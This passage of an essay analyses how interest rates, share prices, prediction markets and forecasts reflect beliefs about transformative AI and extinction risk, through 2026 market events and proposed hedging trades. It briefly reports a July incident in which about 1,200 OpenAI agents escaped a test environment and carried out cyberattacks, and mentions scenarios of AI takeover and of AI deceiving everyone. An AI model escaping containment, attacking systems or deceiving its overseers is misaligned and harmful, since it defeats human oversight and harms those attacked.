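If transformative AI arrives in ten years, the holder of a thirty-year bond is in the position of the last row, since she must then survive twenty dangerous years before the bond repays her. Rising wealth also makes later payments less valuable to her. Even if consumption grows 30% a year, it takes about nine years to rise tenfold, so somebody who collects a month after the technology arrives is hardly richer than before and still values the money.

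Kalshi's contract is close to the first row, because OpenAI could announce AGI long before any catastrophe. Its price should be almost free of both distortions, apart from cases where an AI takeover came before any announcement. But people can usually check only a statement or a test result within a month. It takes years to find out whether a technology has changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so the risk of doom and the growth in wealth would affect the price of a contract on that. The 26% and 44% in the April prices therefore need little correction for doom, but they can't be read as chances of transformative AI.

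### An argument from prices in 2023

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used market prices as evidence in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 10% to 45%, defining AGI as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimated 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before. The least likely step, at 16%, was that running such an AI to do one person's work would cost less than $25 an hour.

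Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue in an appendix that investors also doubted AGI would arrive within twenty years. Like Chow and colleagues, they thought that interest rates should be high whether investors expected AGI to go well or to be deadly. They also thought that hopeful investors should bid up companies that would supply or own AGI, while fearful ones should lower the prices of factories and other productive assets and raise the prices of enjoyable consumption goods. They found neither pattern. In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2%, which they called "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving in the next twenty years, and the thirty-year rate was 1.6%. Share prices looked normal to them.

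The one-year interest rate is poor evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Under the Ramsey rule, it depends on growth and danger in the coming year, so investors certain that AGI would arrive in 2040 could accept 1.2% in 2023. The thirty-year rate is more relevant. The risk of doom raises it, so it can reflect a fear of deadly AGI that a dated contract would miss because its holders collect only if they survive. But the thirty-year rate is not precise enough to choose between the estimates of the essay and its judges. In the model of Chow and colleagues, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only half a percentage point to the rate, while a 45% chance adds about three points. A rate of 1.6% is evidence against the top of the judges' range, but it can hardly distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.4% chance.

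The test of share prices has a different weakness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe what prices would look like if AGI were coming and safe, or coming and deadly, but investors may see some chance of both. The prospect of safe AGI raises a chip maker's share price and the prospect of catastrophe lowers it, so the price could look normal even if investors consider both likely. Comparing the prices of productive assets and consumption goods would have been a better test for fear of catastrophe, because people can enjoy consumption goods before one happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list prices for technology companies and natural resources, but none for consumption goods.

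Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in early 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed that transformative AGI would be worth $100 trillion a year, about as much as the whole world then produced. If Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years, it should have been worth $10 trillion before any discount for time, more than a thousand times its actual value. They concluded that its investors did not believe it could build transformative AGI by 2043 and profit from it.

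Fear of doom explains little of that gap. Suppose Anthropic's investors held the beliefs in the example, with a 40% chance of transformative AI and a 75% chance that it would be fatal if it arrived. If the 10% chance of success applies once the technology exists, the company would be worth 0.4 × 0.25 × $10 trillion, or $1 trillion. That leaves a factor of about 250 to explain. Money is worth less to investors in a tenfold boom, which could account for a factor of 10 with logarithmic utility, or 100 with a γ of 2. Even these factors may be too large, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to be worth several times today's world output, and larger profits would offset some of the discount.

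The guess about who would own the gains matters more than the risk of doom. If Anthropic had only a 1% chance of capturing 1% of the value, its expected share would be a hundred times smaller than if it were certain to capture that 1%. That is 25 times the effect of doom. The valuation was good evidence that investors did not expect Anthropic to own a large part of a transformed economy, but weaker evidence that they did not expect the transformation.

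The valuation has since moved towards what the appendix would have counted as a sign of transformative AGI. Reuters has reported that Anthropic's share listing could value it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times, and in early November 2026 traders on Polymarket gave a 65.5% chance to a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The range Reuters reported is roughly 400 times the 2023 figure and 15% to 20% of the $10 trillion. Under the appendix's method, it would imply that investors see a 15% to 20% chance of transformative AGI if they have no fear of doom, and a 60% to 80% chance if d is 75%.

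Few people would accept either conclusion from one company's price, and the appendix gives a reason not to. It lists Alphabet, at $1.54 trillion, and Microsoft, at $2.33 trillion, among companies with normal valuations in May 2023. If those prices did not imply transformative AGI, a similar price for Anthropic doesn't have to either. Investors may just expect Anthropic to become a very large software business.

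Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also noted that Alphabet had $115 billion in cash and could easily have hired more AI researchers, and they took its restraint as a sign that its managers doubted AGI would come soon. That argument is weaker now that the largest technology firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital investment, though such spending is compatible with many beliefs about AI. They called public market prices only "weak" evidence, partly because markets had been slow to foresee the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones. They trusted the behaviour of Alphabet's managers and Anthropic's investors more because these people were better informed, but this evidence has changed the most.

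### Forecasts without money at stake

Unpaid forecasters seem to be a better source than any market on when dangerous technology will arrive, because they have no payout that depends on surviving it. Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus to sort AI releases. By late July 2026, about 1,900 volunteers on Metaculus had forecast the date of the first general AI system, and their median was October 2032.

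Kalshi's April prices reach even odds about two years earlier than Metaculus's forecast. Fear of doom would make the market's date later, not earlier. The more likely cause is that Metaculus requires a system that passes several demanding tests, while Kalshi requires only a statement by OpenAI. Definitions can matter more than anything else in these comparisons. By late 2023, Metaculus put the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 above 95%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their much stricter version 0.4% by 2043. Neither Metaculus's forecasters nor Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had bet money on the outcome.

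Forecasters who work for free may still care about their scores, and a score has the same problem as a payout. Suppose a website applies the Brier score to the question of whether transformative AI will arrive by a certain date. A forecaster with the beliefs in the example sees a 60% chance of living to see that it hasn't arrived and a 10% chance of living to see that it has. In the other 30% nobody scores her. If she forecasts f, her expected penalty is

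0.6 × f² + 0.1 × (1 − f)²,

which is smallest when f is 14.3%. This is the probability given survival, and she reports it even though she believes that the true chance is 40%. She has no reason to go as low as 1.6%, because points on a website are worth as much to her in a boom as in an ordinary year. A volunteer who ignores her score, or someone answering an anonymous survey, can simply say 40%.

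In principle, the difference between an honest forecast and a bet could therefore show how much the forecasters fear AI. If the same people said 40% in a survey and traded a fixed-date contract at a price that came to 14.3% after correcting for wealth, dividing the contract's odds of 1 to 6 by the survey's odds of 2 to 3 would give 0.25, so their d would be 75%. The survey and the contract would need to have the same participants, definition and deadline. But Metaculus forecasters are volunteers, and people who think AI is important are more likely to volunteer to forecast it. Most money in the bond market belongs to people who have never made such a forecast. A gap between Metaculus forecasts and bond prices could mean that investors fear doom, or only that investors have thought less about AI and volunteers are more excited by it.

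## Markets in September 2026 and trades that would pay before a catastrophe

In September 2026, many people who had given little thought to extinction by AI, including investors, heard about it within a few days. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI under human control, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

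The next weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and carried out cyberattacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. President Trump dismissed it, arguing that a slowdown would only help China.

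### The trading day of 14 September

Markets reopened on Monday 14 September. Reuters reported that chipmakers fell by about 6% and Nvidia by 3.4%, while two cyber-security firms rose by 13% to 14%. The ten-year Treasury yield went above 5%, which it had last reached in 2023.

The rise in yields had several possible causes besides AI. Oil prices were rising, with Brent crude at $108 a barrel on the Tuesday, and governments were borrowing heavily. The week before, British ten-year yields had reached their highest level since 2007, and the Federal Reserve was due to announce its interest rate decision on the Wednesday. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait*, written for bond investors, asked how they should price a threat to human survival and advised them to worry about inflation and borrowing first.

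The share prices fit the AI news better, but mostly because of what the news means for companies if people survive. The leading developers will need fewer chips if they slow down, and other companies will spend more on security if AI agents break into their systems. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cyber-security firm, had already more than doubled in six months and stood at nearly 200 times forecast earnings, according to *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a column from The Economist carried by Hindustan Times.

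Fear of doom alone would have pushed the cyber-security firms down too. In the formula from the section on shares, an extra 0.13 percentage points of yearly hazard takes 6% off a share worth 50 times its dividend, about what the chipmakers lost, and more than 11% off a share worth 100 times its dividend. Shares as expensive as CrowdStrike's should therefore have been among those that fell most. Some fear of doom may still have affected prices that day, but something much stronger outweighed it for these firms.

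Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year. If investors had gone from seeing no risk to adopting that figure, the ten-year real yield would have risen by about a point and, as in the earlier example, a share worth 50 times its dividend would have lost about a third of its value. Nothing like that happened to the US market as a whole. Yields would move less if investors expected extinction mainly to follow booms.

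Investors may not have believed the warnings. Michael Burry, who predicted the US housing crash, called the push to slow AI "self-serving". Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that he thinks it protects established companies from Chinese and open-source rivals, and that warning about a dangerously powerful product also advertises its power. An investor who agreed with him might expect Amodei's call to help Anthropic's profits without thinking extinction any more likely.

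### From late September to December

Yields kept rising for a while, and on 23 September the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.10% and the ten-year TIPS yield reached 2.78%, its highest since 2008. A growing fear of doom should raise real yields, but CNA's *Trading Day* attributed the rise to figures showing US business activity growing at its fastest pace in more than five years. Even if fear of doom had caused the whole rise of about a tenth of a point since 14 September, investors' estimate of the chance of doom within ten years would have risen by only about one percentage point.

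In October the worry about AI changed. In one week the Nasdaq-100 fell by 5.5% and the ten-year yield by about 17 basis points. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) attributes this to signs of slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and falling prices for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. On 22 October an index of chipmakers fell by as much as 7.3%, and Treasuries had their best day in more than a year. Investors were also buying Treasuries because of worries about French debt and tension in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Treasuries surge as worldwide worries spark rush to safety*.

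Fear of doom should make shares and long-term bonds fall together. In October bonds rose as AI shares fell. That is what one would expect if investors thought AI would earn less and the economy would grow more slowly. (Shares and bonds falling together would not prove much either, since inflation and higher interest rates have the same effect.)

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite then had its weakest November since 2008. Reuters' *Stocks start December higher as dollar eases, Fed and AI in focus* lists worries about AI companies financing one another, a Democratic sweep in the midterm elections, and the sudden removal and reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic went public at a lower valuation than investors had expected, and OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. After Huang's return, Nvidia had its best week since May 2023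 (Heffernan 2026, *The Week Ahead, 30 November 2026*).

On 2 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,401, up 8.1% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). The ten-year yield was 5.08%, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Less than three months after millions of people read that AI might kill everyone, investors were focused mainly on profits, politics and the Fed.

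### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect a catastrophe should have a use for such a market. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he accepts that nobody can collect after the end of the world but says pessimists could profit from earlier signs of trouble. They could short some markets, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, or bet on larger price swings. He suggests they could then send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain.

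Cowen put this to people at a conference in Berkeley, and many replied that the end would come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI would deceive everyone. He thinks this reply undermines their case, since if markets will not fall even partly in advance, neither the arguments nor the events of the coming years will persuade any more investors. He asks why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence would not win over more people.

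In August 2026 Cowen proposed a specific trade in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. Chivers also saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen suggested owning shares and also spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price, in this case one far below the current price. With the S&P 500 at 7,400, an option to sell it at 3,700 costs little and pays only if the index more than halves. The buyer can't lose more than she paid for the option, and Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm at which she could cash in. If pessimists still won't buy, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things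 to be so bad.

Many people worried about AI safety do trade on their views, but by buying. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that they have mostly advised him to buy, starting with Nvidia. Some recommended call options on share indexes, which pay if prices rise a long way. As he summarises their view, AI will advance enormously, and this has a real chance of ending in extinction. Investors can profit only from the first part of that view, because nobody could collect after extinction.

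Suppose a call option costs 1 and pays 20 in an AI boom, and two investors both see a 40% chance of transformative AI. One thinks it has a 5% chance of being fatal, the other an 85% chance. The option's expected payout is 7.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so both gain on average from buying it, and we can't tell their views apart from their trades. (If everybody became ten times as rich in the boom, the payout would be worth a tenth as much to each investor, and neither should buy.) Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell from optimism. His point explains why they aren't short, but it doesn't answer Cowen's proposal, which lets them keep their shares and add the puts.

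### Whether others will agree in time

A more serious objection to Cowen came from a reader of the 2023 post in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish recommended betting on higher real interest rates. The reader argued that traders correct a wrong price because they expect others to agree with them later, which lets them profit from having been early. Usually an event convinces the others. Investors who saw in early 2020 that the coronavirus would spread could buy put options, and within weeks everyone else could see it too. With AI there may be no such moment, because the catastrophe that would settle the argument would kill the traders on both sides.

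The market price would then reflect only what people will believe in a few years. A low price for extinction risk might mean that people will be alive and calm in 2030, or that they will die before anyone becomes alarmed. The reader contrasted AI with an asteroid, which astronomers could see coming and agree about. He also cited the housing crash, in which some traders were right and became rich but had too little money to move the whole market beforehand.

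This objection goes too far in one respect, because a trader can profit if enough investors become somewhat more worried, even if not everybody agrees that the end is near. If investors went from seeing no risk to seeing a 10% chance of doom within ten years, a ten-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment would lose about 10% of its value, and someone who had bet against it would gain that much with years left to spend it. But the objection holds if AI gives no warning that outsiders recognise, and on that point Cowen and the pessimists at the conference disagree about AI, not finance.

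A later forum post gave a different argument against the interest-rate bet, using an imaginary machine that turns $1 into $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. If money is useless by then, because people are dead or unimaginably rich, the machine's last owner gets nothing. Nobody would pay for it the day before, so nobody would pay the previous owner either, and it is worthless today. An ordinary machine with the same payout would be worth about $99 now, since patient buyers would bid up its price.

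On this view, a bet on higher interest rates ties up the investor's money until it is useless, unless ordinary savers become alarmed first. The post's author reckoned that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved, because even the richest investors can't spend enough to move them. Interest rates would then reflect the beliefs of well-off consumers in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

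The argument is sound if everyone knows the date and that money will be worthless afterwards. When investors disagree about both, those who expect AI to arrive later, or to leave money useful, will still buy the machine. The author conceded that it was unrealistic to assume money would be useless. Another reader said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares, because these offered better returns than bets on interest rates.

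Chow and colleagues' other suggestion, to borrow, doesn't depend on persuading anyone, and neither do the prepaid bets that Caplan offers.

### How much warning a trade needs

For Cowen's puts to help a pessimist, other investors have to notice the danger and sell, the seller of the option has to pay, and she needs time to use the money. How much time matters more than one might expect. Suppose she earns and spends $100,000 a year and buys $5,000 of puts that pay 50 times their cost if the market crashes within the year. The crash comes and she receives $250,000. With logarithmic utility, spreading the sum evenly over the T years she has left is worth as much to her as

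$100,000 × T × log(1 + 2.5 / T)

in ordinary spending money, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Time between the payout and the end | What the $250,000 is worth to her | Yearly chance of such a crash at which the puts break even |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $203,000 | 2.5% |
| One year | $125,000 | 4% |
| One month | $29,000 | 17% |
| One week | $9,400 | 53% |
| None | nothing | no chance is high enough |

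If a catastrophe would follow a year of visible alarm, the puts are a reasonable purchase for somebody who sees a 4% chance of one each year. If the alarm would last only a week, she would have to think a catastrophe more likely than not. If the crash also halved her income, she would need the money more, and with a year of alarm a 2.8% chance would be enough. Giving the payout away, as Cowen suggests, also makes the puts more worthwhile, because many poor people can use in a month what one person can't.

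Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, well below 4%. But puts also pay in ordinary crashes, so the danger from AI has to justify only part of their price. Suppose ordinary crashes make the $5,000 of puts worth $3,750, and the other $1,250 is what sellers charge for taking the risk. An extra 1% chance of an AI crash with a year to spare adds $1,250, so she breaks even. If half of AI catastrophes came without warning, it would add only $625, and she would lose an average of $625 a year. Whether Cowen's trade is good for someone with Hubinger's beliefs therefore depends on fairly small differences in how much sellers charge and how much warning she expects, so failing to buy it is weak evidence that she is insincere.

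Even a slow catastrophe might not bring a crash. Another forum writer pointed out that if AI systems were running most companies, share prices could soar while life got worse for humans. A put can also pay nothing if a boom comes before the crash. If the S&P 500 doubled from 7,400 to 14,800 and then fell by 60%, it would be at 5,920, and a long-dated put with a strike price of 3,700 would still pay nothing. Buying new puts each year solves this but means paying a premium every year.

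### The trades people have proposed

| Trade | What makes it pay | Main difficulty for someone who expects doom |
|---|---|---|
| Index puts far below the current price | A very large fall in shares | Expire worthless in a boom or a sudden catastrophe |
| Futures on volatility | Investors expecting larger price swings | Usually lose value while the buyer waits |
| Bet against long inflation-linked bonds | Rising real yields | Other worries can push yields down first |
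| Insurance against default by regional banks | Bank failures, for instance after AI-assisted hacking | The seller may be in trouble too |
| A custom contract with a bank | An event that both sides define in advance | Expensive, and the bank must survive the event |

An investor who bets on volatility doesn't have to predict which way prices will move, but she usually loses money while waiting for volatility to rise. VIXM, a fund that holds futures on expected swings in US shares, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Even the panic at the start of the pandemic only returned it to its level about three and a half years earlier.

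A bet that real yields will rise can also be hard to hold while waiting for it to pay. Someone who sells short $100 of a thirty-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment gains about $26 if its yield rises by one point. If the yield falls by 17 basis points, as the ten-year Treasury yield did in that week of October, she loses about $5 and may have to hand over more collateral or close the bet. Many investors were betting that autumn that Treasury prices would fall further, for reasons unrelated to extinction, and some bought the bonds back when prices rose.

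The newsletter Strange Loop Canon suggested that a pessimist with a few million dollars could ask a bank to create a new product, such as an "AI Collapse Linked Note" or a swap with no end date that pays out when a defined catastrophe occurs. Its writer at first thought Cowen's critics were wrong, but came to agree that people who can't say what will happen or when have almost nothing to bet on. They can still stake their reputations on specific predictions or try to change other people's minds.

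The Economist's column says there is little point in buying protection from sellers who will not be around to pay, and adds that in a takeover the natural sellers would be the AI systems. For smaller dangers it suggests insurance against defaults by regional banks, since hackers often target finance and smaller firms are more vulnerable. Ordinary insurance against AI damage is harder to get. An organisation that writes standard policies for US insurers published a template in 2026 that excludes many claims for damage caused by generative AI, and several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks.

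Investors who bet against AI companies mostly expect AI to earn too little. In February 2026 Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* described traders shorting the bonds of large technology firms and the shares of Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to sell computing power to OpenAI. If AI were heading towards the catastrophe that pessimists fear, these traders would probably lose money, at least until the alarm began, because AI would be succeeding. Large bets against AI companies are also hard to place because banks have been wary of taking the other side since their losses in 2008. Betting on AI's success is risky too. Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

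Few of these trades would have paid off in the months after the September warnings. A put bought at the start of the year with a strike price at half the S&P 500's level would have been nearly worthless by 2 December. Someone who bet on 14 September that the ten-year Treasury yield would rise from 5% was ahead nine days later, behind on 22 October and slightly ahead again in early December, before counting the cost of holding the position. Shares in cyber-security firms or puts on chipmakers, bought before 14 September, would have done better that day, and their owners would have had plenty of time to use the gains.
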